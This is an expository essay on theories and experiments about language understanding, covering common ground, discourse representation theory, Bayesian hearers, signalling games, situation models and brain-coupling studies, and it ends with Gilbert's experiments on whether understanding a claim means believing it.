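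Geurts proposes that nobody can have a commitment to another person unless that person accepts it. If Fred tells Wilma he will mow the lawn and she replies that he must be joking, he has no commitment to her to mow it. In symbols, if C(a, b, p), then C(b, a, C(a, b, p)), where C(a, b, p) means that a has a commitment to b regarding p. The rule also applies to its own result, without end. So when two people share a commitment, it is automatically common ground between them at every order, and neither has to think about what the other thinks.

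On this account, the speaker and hearer don't need matching beliefs. If Ana lies that the key is in the drawer and Ben pretends to believe her, both are committed to the key being there, though neither believes it. Geurts thinks that commitment and belief usually go together, but admits that his arguments for this need more work.

He also doubts that all communication involves common ground of either kind. Someone who picks up an anonymous pamphlet two years after its author wrote it can still understand it. But for its claims to become mutual belief, the author would need beliefs about what this reader would think of his sincerity, and he knows nothing about her.

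### A record for each thing mentioned

Context sets also have difficulty with pronouns. Akman discusses a pair of examples from the linguist Barbara Partee in *On an alleged problem with Stalnaker's representation of context*. If someone says "Exactly one of the ten balls is not in the bag. It is under the sofa", "it" is the missing ball. If they say "Exactly nine of the ten balls are in the bag. It is under the sofa", the second sentence is confusing. But the two opening sentences are true in the same worlds, so they leave the same context set.

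Stalnaker replied that his framework was never meant as a theory of pronouns, and agreed that the difference needs explaining. But Akman notes that what people are doing together can make an object available for a pronoun to refer to, even if the speaker didn't mention it. If he and his daughter are tidying up her toys and he says that exactly nine of the ten balls are in the bag, she can sensibly answer "It is under the sofa", because they are both looking for the tenth.

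In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently developed theories that include a record of each thing mentioned. In Kamp's, called discourse representation theory, the hearer builds a mental representation consisting of a list of *discourse referents*, which stand for the things under discussion, and a list of conditions on them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Discourse Representation Theory*, 2007). *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (2020) traces the idea of discourse referents to Lauri Karttunen's work in the late 1960s.

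Suppose Ben hears "A key was in a box." Ignoring tense, his record is

[x, y : key(x), box(y), in(x, y)].

Then he hears "Ana moved it to the drawer." This adds a referent a for Ana, a referent d for the drawer, and a referent v for "it", with the condition moved(a, v, d). Because v comes from a pronoun, Ben must equate it with a referent already on the list. If he chooses v = x, the sentence means that Ana moved the key. The theory also allows him to choose the box, so he has to decide using what he knows about keys, boxes and drawers. The finished record is true if all its referents can be matched to real individuals that meet all the conditions.

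The theory also explains why pronouns can't refer back to some earlier phrases. "It is brass" makes no sense after "There is no key in the box" because "no" puts the key's referent into a smaller record inside the main one, and a pronoun outside that smaller record can't refer to it. Conditionals create inner records too. In "If Ana finds a key, she keeps it", pronouns in the record for the second half can refer to things introduced in the record for the first, so "it" can be the key. The sentence is true if every way of matching the first record to the world extends to a way of matching the second. This correctly makes the sentence mean that Ana keeps every key she finds, although "a key" usually seems to be about just one.

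Heim compared the record to a file, with each sentence changing one file into another. *PLA, compositional dynamics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, points out that in this kind of system a context can grow as well as shrink. Stalnaker's intersection can only shrink it. In a room that contains only a key, a box and a drawer, the word "something" introduces a new referent that could be any of the three, so one possibility becomes three. The words "is a key" then reduce the three to one.

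Discourse representation theory fits the situation-building reading of "sharing" best of the four, since Ben can keep such a record without believing it. The theory also explains how he can follow a story about people he has never heard of. But it assumes that he knows what a key is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* acknowledges that theories of this family simply stipulate that a person has the concept of a horse, without explaining what having that concept involves.

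### A hearer who weighs the speaker

So far Ben has either accepted Ana's claim or not. A Bayesian model lets him believe it to a degree. Before she speaks, he thinks the chance that the key is in the drawer is 0.2, which is his *prior* probability. He also thinks that she would say "drawer" with probability 0.9 if it were there and 0.05 if it weren't. When she says it, Bayes's theorem gives his new, or *posterior*, probability:

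(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

Suppose instead he thinks that Ana says "drawer" half the time wherever the key is. Then his probability stays at 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. If he takes her for a prankster who says "drawer" with probability 0.1 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, his probability falls to 0.04. He has understood the sentence equally well each time, but his belief has gone up, stayed the same and gone down. Full belief adoption is the special case in which he is certain that she would never say "drawer" unless the key was there.

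Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, separates two questions that such numbers combine: how accurate the speaker's information is, and how sincere she is. If your friend Joe tells you on a spring-like morning in Palo Alto that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside, his weather app may be set to Chicago, or he may be joking. (If he then puts on shorts, that is evidence too.)

In this example, the separation changes what Ben concludes about Ana's mind but not what he concludes about the key. Suppose she is always sincere, and the 0.9 and 0.05 reflect only her poor memory. When she says "drawer", he is 82% confident that the key is there and certain that she believes it is. If instead her memory is perfect and the same numbers reflect occasional mischief, he is still 82% confident that the key is in the drawer, but now only 82% confident that she believes it is.

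Gmytrasiewicz calculates sincerity by treating the speaker as someone who chooses words to serve her own goals, given her beliefs about the hearer. A message can then carry information that isn't part of its literal content. In the "Cheryl's Birthday" puzzle, Cheryl lists ten dates:

| Month | Possible days |
|---|---|
| May | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | 17, 18 |
| July | 14, 16 |
| August | 14, 15, 17 |

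Cheryl tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. The two then talk only about who knows her birthday, without mentioning any dates. Albert says that he doesn't know it, but knows that Bernard doesn't know either. The 18th and 19th each appear only once in Cheryl's list, so Bernard would know the birthday if he had either of them. Albert can rule this out only if the month is neither May nor June. Bernard then says that he now knows, which rules out the 14th, since it appears in both July and August. Albert says that now he knows too, so the month must be July, where only the 16th is left.

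These models of other people's models have to stop somewhere, so Gmytrasiewicz limits them to a finite number of levels and assumes that agents at the lowest level process a message according to its literal meaning. This assumption matters because the Bayesian calculation shows what Ben should do with a message he understands, but doesn't by itself explain his understanding. If Ana says "drawer" half the time wherever the key is, her word has the same effect on Ben's probabilities as a cough or a word in a language he doesn't know, even though he understands only "drawer".

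### Signals that start without meanings

Lewis's theory of convention offers one explanation of how a signal first gets a meaning. Suppose Ana can see whether the key is in the box or the drawer, and Ben can't. She holds up a red or green card, then he opens either the box or the drawer. They both win if he finds the key. Ana has four ways to choose a card based on where the key is, and Ben has four ways to choose where to look based on the card, which makes sixteen combinations. Two of these always succeed, because Ana and Ben both use red for the box and green for the drawer, or both use the reverse. Two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time if the two places are equally likely.

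Another color would work as well as red for boxes, as long as Ana and Ben settle on the same arrangement. Lewis thought an agreement or an established practice could give each of them reason to expect the other to follow it, and that languages rest on conventions of this kind.

Later work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms and others showed that the players don't need to reason. Suppose each player starts with a weight of 1 on every option, chooses at random in proportion to the weights, and adds 1 to the weight of the choice they just made whenever the two succeed. If Ana's red card leads Ben to the key in the drawer, her chance of using red for the drawer next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does his chance of opening the drawer when he sees red. In this simplest case, where the key is equally likely to be in either place, they will eventually settle on one of the two successful arrangements.

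Ana and Ben can have any internal workings, as long as her dispositions fit his. Ana could be a person and Ben a machine with two levers. This is good evidence that communication can work with very little overlap in world-models, but much weaker evidence about understanding. The red card might mean "The key is in the drawer" or "Open the drawer", and nothing in the game determines which. Ben needs no picture of a drawer with a key in it, or of Ana. The game also assumes that both players benefit from success and that the world is already divided into two places and two actions. Human languages have to work for people who must first sort the world into kinds of thing, and who may not sort it alike.

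### One word in two different minds

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a post on an online forum, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) ask how people whose models of the world may differ can attach a word to the same thing. In their example, Alice and Bob hear Carol say that the fox jumped. Each has a probabilistic world-model containing many variables, and each turns Carol's words into values for some of them. But these variables are internal to each listener, and the two models may be organised quite differently, so it is unclear in what sense Alice and Bob give the sentence the same meaning.

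Children can often learn a word from a few examples, or even one. They couldn't do this if a word could stand for any way of sorting the possible visual inputs into two groups. If a child's visual input is a million bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), picking out the right sorting would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. So there must be relatively few things that a word can attach to, and the child must have found most of them before learning the word.

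Wentworth and Lorell first consider clusters of similar things. A mathematical result shows when the clusters in two people's models will correspond:

- *Predictive agreement*: both people expect the same distribution of new observations.
- *Mediation*: once someone knows which cluster a thing belongs to, its features give no further information about one another.
- *Redundancy*: someone can still tell which cluster a thing belongs to when any one feature is missing.

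If all three conditions hold, each person's cluster label nearly determines the other's. For keys, redundancy seems plausible, because Ben can recognise a key without seeing its colour or feeling its weight. Mediation is more doubtful. Big keys tend to be heavy, so even after Ben knows that something is a key, he can still learn something about its weight from its size.

Wentworth and Lorell tried the idea on a standard dataset of about 150 irises, each with four measurements. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as two people. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information per flower. Given one run's label, only 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about the other's, so the runs largely agreed. This is an easy test, since both runs used the same program and the same measurements.

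Wentworth and Lorell also sketch a richer model for rigid objects. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, and all its parts move together, so two observers who predict its parts' movements equally well should end up with corresponding variables for its shape and its path. Nouns such as "teacup" could then stand for clusters of shapes, and verbs such as "fall" for clusters of paths. They admit that the sketch has large gaps. It doesn't specify which features people use to cluster shapes, and it doesn't yet handle adjectives or several objects at once. One reader objected that the post conflates the concepts people have, the smaller number they can communicate, and the still smaller number that have established words.

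On this proposal, two people's world-models can differ in their internal machinery, but they must make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. (Wentworth is willing to assume that people agree at least about what is near what in space and time.) The proposal requires much more agreement than the card game does, and probably too much. A locksmith and Ben have different expectations about the next key they will see, but they can still talk about keys. A realistic version would need to allow approximate agreement in predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to do this.

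Even a complete version of the result would not solve Quine's rabbit problem. The result shows that two people's variables carry the same information, but a variable for the presence of a rabbit carries exactly the same information as one for the presence of undetached rabbit parts. We would need a separate theory to settle which of the two a variable is about.

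## Reading experiments and brain recordings: do people build a model of what is described?

Discourse representation theory assumes that listeners keep a mental record of the things under discussion, but experiments are needed to test whether they do. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, until the early 1980s most cognitive psychologists thought that readers build and store a representation of the text, not of what it describes. It is hard to test which idea is right, because someone who remembers the text of a story can usually answer questions about the situation too. Experimenters therefore use small changes to a text that either change the situation a lot or leave it the same.

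### Turtles and a sweatshirt

Bransford, Barclay and Franks found such a change in 1972. People listened to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later memory test, they often said they had heard a version that ended in "beneath it". They rarely made this mistake when the original sentence put the turtles *beside* the log.

In both versions, the two sentences differ by one pronoun. If the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log, so both sentences describe the same scene. If the turtles are beside the log, a fish beneath them is in a different place from a fish beneath the log. People apparently confused sentences because the scenes were the same, and not just because the sentences sounded alike.

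The effect is less dependable than this suggests. Jahn (2004) used the same kind of test and, in the first of four experiments, reproduced the result only when the text signalled that the spatial relations mattered causally. For example, readers have more reason to care where a fish is if it eats turtles. A Bulgarian replication attempt by Rachev in 2025 did not find the pattern that Bransford, Barclay and Franks reported, though *Sentence memory*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as uninformative.

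A memory test also doesn't show when people worked out the scene. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, tested readers in the middle of a story instead. In one story, John does some warm-up exercises, either puts on his sweatshirt or takes it off, and goes jogging. The story continues with John but doesn't mention the sweatshirt again. Soon afterwards, the word "sweatshirt" appears and the reader must say whether it occurred in the story. Readers responded faster if John had put the sweatshirt on, although the word was equally far back in both versions. In another experiment, readers also got through a later sentence about the sweatshirt faster if John still had it with him.

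John is wearing his sweatshirt, so it is more than merely near him. Langston, Kramer and Glenberg, in *The Representation of Space in Mental Models derived from Text*, tested whether nearness alone is enough to make an object come to mind more easily. In one of their texts, Sam decorates an aquarium. He puts down a castle, then a plastic diver to its right, then a rock under the diver. Finally he puts some seaweed either to the left or to the right of the rock. Seaweed on the left ends up directly below the castle, but the text never says so. If readers are inspecting something like a picture, they should notice that the seaweed is next to the castle, and the castle should come to mind more easily.

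In seven experiments, Langston and colleagues made 25 comparisons of response times for near and far objects. The differences ranged from 54 milliseconds in the predicted direction to 54 milliseconds in the opposite direction, with no consistent pattern. They concluded that readers can form spatial representations but do not automatically notice relations that the text leaves unstated. They also thought it likely that readers represent how things connect or function together, not how far apart they are. The phrase "picture of the world" is therefore a bit misleading, since Ben may represent the key as being in the drawer without representing how far the drawer is from the box.

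### What readers keep track of

Zwaan and Radvansky list five dimensions of a situation model: time, space, causation, motivation, and the people and objects involved. In their *event-indexing model*, a reader treats each clause as describing an event and gives it an index on each dimension. The more indexes the event shares with the relevant parts of the situation model so far, the easier it is to add.

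In their example, Peter takes a lift to the fifth floor and then goes to talk to his professor. The second event is easy to add because it involves the same man, in the same building, at about the same time, and because it explains why he took the lift. A sentence about a woman in another city ten years earlier would be harder to add.

There is good evidence that readers routinely keep track of causes. In experiments by Murray Singer and colleagues, some people read that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire, and others read that he placed the bucket by the bonfire. Both groups then read that the fire went out. When asked whether water extinguishes fire, people who had read about the pouring answered faster, presumably because they had just used this fact to connect the two events.

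The evidence that readers track space is weaker. Zwaan and Radvansky see no strong evidence that they do so spontaneously, though they can when asked. In a well-known series of experiments, people memorised a map of a building and then read about a character moving through it. They responded fastest to questions about objects in the room where the character was, but memorising the map must have made it fairly obvious that location would matter.

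Other studies compare people rather than sentences. Gernsbacher, Varner and Faust (1990) gave college students stories in writing, in speech and in pictures. Students who understood the written stories well also tended to understand the spoken ones (a correlation of 0.92) and the picture stories (0.82). The picture stories contained no text, so Zwaan and Radvansky attribute the shared skill to building situation models. General intelligence or attention might also explain some of the correlation.

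A study of children is harder to explain in that way. Schneider and Körkel (1989) had children read about a soccer match and recall what they could. Third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in the text, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%. Knowledge of the game apparently made up for the younger children's weaker reading skills. We would expect this if readers build a situation model partly from their world-models, as Ben does when he infers that the key has left the box.

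### Reading that stops short

The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues describe *good-enough* comprehension, in which readers settle for an interpretation that is adequate for the task at hand, even if the words don't support it. One of their examples is: "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib." Grammatically, Anna dressed herself, but many readers say both that she dressed the baby and that the baby played in the crib. They seem to first take "the baby" as the person Anna dressed, and they don't fully abandon this reading when the rest of the sentence rules it out.

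Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the man with the ark was Noah, an error called the *Moses illusion*. People are much less likely to be fooled if the question names Richard Nixon, so they don't ignore the name completely. They seem to check only whether it roughly fits.

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah's ark. This Moses illusion is evidence against the idea that people work out exactly what a sentence says and then build a model of that situation. They may still build a model, though. The obvious explanation is that they recall the story of the Flood and answer from that, in which case their model would come more from memory than from the question.

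A sentence can also seem to make sense when there is no situation to model. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, give the example "More people have been to Russia than I have." Many readers accept it at first, but it makes no sense, because it compares a number of people with nothing. So feeling that you understood a sentence is poor evidence that you built a situation model.

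How much of a model readers build depends on why they are reading. Singer and Halldorson (1996) gave people one of two short texts in which Terry phones the dentist, either because he is unhappy with his dental health or because he is unhappy with his dental bill. People who read the text about his dental health were quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments, presumably because they had inferred that Terry was making one. This difference disappeared when the experimenters told people to proofread the texts.

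Even people who are trying to picture a scene leave a lot out. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues (2023), people pictured, as vividly as they could, scenes described in short sentences, and often gave the person in the scene no particular age, build or clothes. Drożdż and Heilbron found that some small language models are better than people at keeping track of which object is where.

Zwaan and Radvansky accept that tasks such as proofreading don't need situation models but claim that all comprehension requires them. This claim risks becoming true by definition, since a defender could say that shallow reading isn't comprehension. It seems safer to say that people often build situation models, usually sketchy ones, and add more detail when the detail matters.

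### The export hypothesis

Casto and colleagues propose that shallow and deep understanding involve different parts of the brain. Much of their evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Such studies have identified a *core language system* in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. It responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music.

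On this proposal, the language system recognises words, works out how they fit together and produces an abstract representation of the sentence. The representation is similar for paraphrases and even for translations, so it captures more than the exact words. But Casto and colleagues call it shallow because it relies only on patterns in how people use language. They compare the system to early language models such as GPT-2. To understand a sentence deeply, a person must build models of the minds, objects and places it describes. The language system can't do this, so it must *export* information to other systems that can.

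Casto and colleagues' main evidence for shallowness is that the language system responds about as strongly to grammatical nonsense as to meaningful sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" produces as much activity as a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. They infer that world knowledge does not constrain the interpretations the system builds.

This inference is not very secure. A region can respond equally strongly to two sentences and still represent them differently. Its response to an absurd sentence might also reflect the effort of finding a sensible reading. So the result shows that the language system still responds when a sentence is absurd, but it doesn't rule out that the system has information about the absurdity.

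Some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can still think about objects and events normally. This is strong evidence that world knowledge doesn't depend on the language system, but weaker evidence that the system contains none, because the brain might store some of it twice.

Casto and colleagues also point out that a language system limited to plausible sentences would make it hard to learn anything surprising. People can tell each other false or bizarre things, and a listener must be able to represent them before checking them against what she knows, as the engineer does with the minister's claim about the bridge.

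The best evidence that the language system exports information to other brain regions concerns thinking about other minds. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds strongly when people read about what someone believes, but not when they read a logically similar passage about a physical representation, such as a photograph that has gone out of date. It responds even when people read without having to answer questions. It also responds to silent films that require viewers to think about the characters' mental states, so it is not part of the language system, even though it processes some of what a text describes.

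The beliefs in these passages usually belong to a character. If a reader is told that Sally thinks her dog is in the park, her belief is part of the situation described, just as the dog is. The experiments are therefore good evidence that readers build a model of the situation, but they don't show that readers routinely model the author.

There is less evidence for the other systems. Some regions that help people predict how physical objects will behave respond more to verbal problems about objects than to verbal problems about people, but solving a problem is different from ordinary reading. Preliminary evidence suggests that passages about places engage regions that people use for navigation. Casto and colleagues ask whether reading a description of a face, such as that of a man's cheekbones and protruding teeth in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, activates the brain region that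 responds to faces, but nobody yet knows.

### What would count as evidence of export

Casto and colleagues propose three standards for such studies:

- *The region should have a specific function.* If a region responds only to faces, activity there is a good sign that the reader has pictured one. Many different tasks activate the anterior cingulate cortex, so activity there could mean almost anything.
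- *Researchers should locate it in each person separately.* Its exact position varies, and averaging many brains together blurs it with its neighbours. A short extra task, such as looking at scenes and then at objects, can find a person's own scene region.
- *It should respond to language above its baseline level*, and ideally about as strongly as it does to other things. In some studies, a region's activity falls below baseline for every text and merely falls less for one topic than another.

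Many well-known results fall short of these standards. Hauk and colleagues (2004) reported that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex in or next to the areas that control the mouth, arm and leg. Supporters of *embodied* theories of language took such findings to show that understanding "kick" involves partly re-enacting a kick. But "next to" can include a large area of the brain, and Casto and colleagues note that some of these effects depend heavily on the task while others have failed to replicate. Dravida and colleagues (2013) found that people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the regions that respond to seeing motion.

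Behavioural evidence for the idea is also mixed. Horchak and Garrido (2021) found that Portuguese speakers who read sentences such as one about dropping a bowling ball on a tomato then responded faster to a picture of a smashed tomato than to one of a whole tomato. Hambric, Sides and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in English, with a preregistered plan, and did not find the effect. English speakers surely know that a bowling ball would smash a tomato, but they may not automatically represent the result in a form that helps them recognise a picture of it.

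Casto and colleagues admit that strong evidence for export so far covers very few systems. They also think activity outside the language system is necessary for deep understanding but may not be sufficient, since a distracted reader can try to build a model and fail. A more basic problem is that researchers have no agreed behavioural test of how deeply someone has understood a text. Suppose a woman reads directions through a city and can answer every question about them, but her navigation regions show no response. A defender of the hypothesis could say her understanding was shallow. Without an independent test of depth, nothing could refute the hypothesis.

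It is also unclear whether export is common or rare in daily life. Casto and colleagues suggest that it is more likely for long passages and for listeners who care about the subject. For example, a doctor's explanation of a treatment will probably lead to more export in someone who has just learned that she has the disease than in other listeners.

### Recording a speaker and her listeners

If understanding means sharing part of a world-model, we might hope to see similar activity in the brains of a speaker and a listener. In *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010) used fMRI to scan one woman while she told an unrehearsed story from her life, then scanned 11 people while they listened to a recording of it.

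For each small region of the brain, they tried to predict a listener's activity from the speaker's activity in the same place. A listener might lag behind the speaker or run ahead of her, so they combined nine copies of the speaker's signal, shifted in time by up to six seconds either way:

L(t) ≈ Σ βₛ S(t − s), for s = −6, −4.5, …, 4.5, 6.

Here L(t) is the listener's activity at time t, S is the speaker's, and each βₛ is a weight that the analysis estimates. A large weight at s = 3, for example, means the listener's activity tends to follow the speaker's by three seconds.

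The speaker's brain activity predicted the listeners' in many areas, including some associated with language and with social thinking. In most of these areas, the listeners' activity lagged by one to three seconds. In some frontal areas it came first, which may mean the listeners were anticipating what she would say.

Stephens and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, they played a story in Russian to 11 people who didn't know the language, and found no significant coupling between them and the Russian speaker. In the second, they compared the original listeners' brain activity with the English speaker's while she told a different story, and again found no significant coupling. So the coupling doesn't come merely from hearing a voice, or from brain activity this woman shows whenever she talks. *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy*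 (2017), which measured blood oxygen by shining light through the skull, also found coupling that disappeared when listeners heard a language they didn't understand.

Stephens and colleagues then tested each listener on the story. Listeners whose brains showed more widespread coupling with the speaker's tended to understand more. The rank correlation was 0.55 (P < 0.07), which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, P < 0.05. With only 11 listeners, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to above 0.8. Stephens and colleagues also report that listeners with more anticipatory coupling understood the story better. These correlations don't show whether coupling helps people understand or whether people who follow a story simply react to it at the right moments.

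Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes (2012), in *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, tried to separate a message's content from its sights and sounds. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, first on 12 people telling stories and then on 12 listeners. The listeners watched videos of two speakers, one laid over the other, and followed one speaker. Two listeners could see and hear the same thing while attending to different stories. The coordination between listeners' and speakers' EEG depended on content, so the shared sights and sounds can't fully explain it.

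These measures show that two brains vary together but not what information they have in common. Zada and colleagues (2024) addressed this by using *embeddings*, a language model's vectors for words in context. They recorded conversations between five pairs of epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains. They used one part of a conversation to learn how the embeddings relate to brain activity, then tested the relation on another part. If a relation learned from the speaker's brain also predicts activity in the listener's, both brains respond similarly to whatever the embeddings capture.

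An earlier version of the study, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, reports such coupling across the language areas. For instance, activity in the speaker's sensorimotor cortex before a word was coupled most strongly with activity in part of the listener's frontal lobe after the word began. We would expect this order if the speaker prepares a word and the listener then interprets it.

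The method is an advance because it ties the coupling to information about particular words in context. But embeddings mix grammar, topic, word meaning and expectations about what comes next. A model learns to compute them from patterns in text, the kind of information that Casto and colleagues attribute to the language system. The pairs might therefore share only what Casto and colleagues call shallow understanding.

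Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to scan both partners at once as they talked freely. They found that speaking and listening rely on highly overlapping representations across the language network. The coupling between partners' brain activity was strongest outside the language network, in areas associated with social cognition. This fits the idea that people in a conversation think about each other as well as the words, but those areas also respond to stories about absent people.

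### One story, two interpretations

Experimenters can keep the words the same and change only what people take them to describe. *Same Story, Different Story* (Yeshurun, Swanson and Simony, 2017) did this with a shortened version, about eleven and a half minutes long, of J. D. Salinger's "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes". In the story, Arthur phones his friend Lee late at night because he can't find his wife, Joanie. A woman is lying in bed next to Lee, and Salinger leaves it unclear whether she is Joanie.

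Before hearing the story, 20 people read that Joanie was having an affair with Lee and was with him now. Another 20 read that Arthur was paranoid and that the woman with Lee was his girlfriend, Rose. Both groups then heard the same recording in an fMRI scanner. Lee is lying when he reassures Arthur if the first introduction is true, but he is a tired friend being patient if the second is.

Yeshurun and colleagues divided the brain into small blocks called *voxels*, each about 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres. For each voxel, they averaged the activity of each group at 450 points in time and calculated the distance between the two averages:

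D = √Σ(c(t) − p(t))²,

where c(t) is the average at time t for the group that expected cheating, and p(t) is the average for the group that expected paranoia. To find out how large D would be by chance, they shuffled the 40 people into two random groups 100,000 times and recalculated it each time. The real groups differed by more than chance in 2,009 voxels. These were in language areas and in the *default mode network*, a set of regions that overlaps with those people use to think about other minds.

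Five raters also judged how differently the two groups would interpret each of the story's 179 segments. In most of the regions concerned, the groups' brain activity differed more in segments where the raters expected more disagreement about what the characters believed, felt or intended. The differences therefore followed the plot, at least roughly, and did not just reflect one group being more alert throughout.

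In *Narrative “twist” shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features* (Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn, 2026), people listened to the same story twice. A twist in the middle changed how they understood it, so the second time they knew what was really going on. Their brain representations shifted too, and because the study compared each person with themselves, differences between groups can't explain the shift. The effects of context in such studies are often small, though. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* (2026) describes its effects as "modest in magnitude".

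The Salinger experiment supports the claim about sharing a picture of the world better than the coupling studies do. Everyone heard the same words, so the words can't explain why the two groups' brain activity differed. People who pictured the same situation responded alike, without having to believe that Arthur, Lee or Joanie existed. But the two groups must also have felt differently about the characters. If Lee's lies angered one group and Arthur's fussing bored the other, emotion alone could make their brain activity diverge at the important moments.

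### Similar activity and shared content

A speaker and a listener can show similar brain activity because a third factor affects both. The Russian control rules out sound alone as the explanation, but people who understand the same story also laugh at the same jokes, struggle with the same difficult sentences and get bored in the same places. These shared reactions would make their brain activity more alike even if they interpreted the story differently.

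People can also have similar brain responses while representing different things. Smith and Jones watched a man on television without recognising him from the train. They saw the same face and heard the same words, so their brain activity would probably have been very similar when Smith said "He is a stockbroker", yet Jones misunderstood which man he meant. Similarly, when Ana lies to Ben about the key, both may represent a key in a drawer, and her brain may well couple with his, but only Ben believes the key is there.

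Some people have vivid mental images when they read and others have none, so two people could understand the same sentence with quite different activity in their visual areas. Low similarity in that activity would be poor evidence that they disagreed about what the sentence meant.

The measurements are also coarse. A voxel in the Salinger study contains at least hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scanner took one reading every 1.5 seconds, long enough for a speaker to say several words. Many different thoughts could produce the same reading. To show that two listeners share the thought that the woman is Joanie, researchers would need to find brain activity specific to that thought. That activity should appear when the story conveys the same fact in other words or in pictures, and altering it should change what the listener says about her. Researchers can rarely test the effect of altering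 it in people.

Coupling is even weaker evidence of common ground. The woman in the 2010 study told her story before any of her listeners heard it, and she didn't know who they would be. Their brains were coupled with hers even though she and her listeners could not take any shared knowledge for granted.

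## Experiments on whether understanding a claim means believing it

According to what psychologists call the *Spinozan* view, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, people at first believe any claim they understand, and rejecting it is a further step that takes effort. An engineer who hears a minister say that a new bridge is safe might believe him for half a second before disbelieving him. According to the *Cartesian* view, which psychologists trace to René Descartes, people can understand a claim without taking a side, and then accept or reject it. If the Spinozan view is right, understanding a claim includes adopting the belief it expresses, though sometimes only briefly.

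Looking at what people end up believing can't settle whether understanding a claim means believing it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) explains why by comparing the mind to a library of a few million books, only a few of them fiction. One librarian reads each new book and tags it red if it is fiction and blue if it is not. Another tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work, but a novel that has just arrived has no tag yet, so it looks like nonfiction. Once both librarians have finished, they classify every book the same way.

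We can tell the two librarians apart by putting *War of the Worlds* on the shelf and stopping each of them from reading it. The first will say she doesn't know yet what sort of book it is, and the second will say it is nonfiction. Similarly, suppose an experimenter interrupts people just as they are judging claims. If minds are Spinozan, people should mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse. If minds are Cartesian, the interruption should affect judgments of true and false claims equally.

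### Twyrins and a tone

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they were going to learn some words of Hopi, a Native American language. The words were invented, so the students could not rely on what they already knew. Each student read 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end, she had to say whether each sentence had been true, false, unlabelled or not in the experiment.

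| | No tone | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The tone made no real difference to correct answers about true sentences but cut correct answers about false ones by 20 points. This difference between true and false sentences is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Other results narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The share of false sentences remembered as true, the mistake that matters most to the theory, rose from 21% to 33% (p = 0.067). Students also responded to the tone more slowly after "false" than after "true" (577 milliseconds against 537, p = 0.058), as expected if rejecting a claim takes extra work.

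Each student heard the tone after only two false sentences, so the 35% comes from about 70 answers. Even after the tone, students remembered a false sentence as false about as often as true.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the tone didn't just make students forget and then guess "true" when they weren't sure. The test included nine sentences the students had never seen. They called 8% of these false and only 3% true, so they leaned towards "false" when they had no information. The students also answered no more slowly about interrupted sentences than about others, which suggests they were no less sure.

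The first reply is a good argument against complete forgetting, but it doesn't address partial forgetting, where a student remembers reading that a twyrin is a doctor but forgets which label came next. The second reply is meant to address partial forgetting, but people can guess quickly.

In a second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real. Interrupting the women with a tone task cut correct answers about fake smiles from 65% to 35% but did not reduce correct answers about real ones. Learning that a smile was fake before seeing it, rather than after, made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues infer that people may be unable to adopt a sceptical attitude in advance. But the analysis included only 18 women, and each saw just one interrupted fake smile labelled beforehand and one labelled afterwards, so it could easily have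 missed a real difference.

In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Later they had to speed-read some false sentences, such as "Glarks have brown fur". When one of these sentences came up again as a question about ten seconds later, they were more likely to judge it true. This fits the Spinozan view, but the sentence may also have seemed true because it was familiar.

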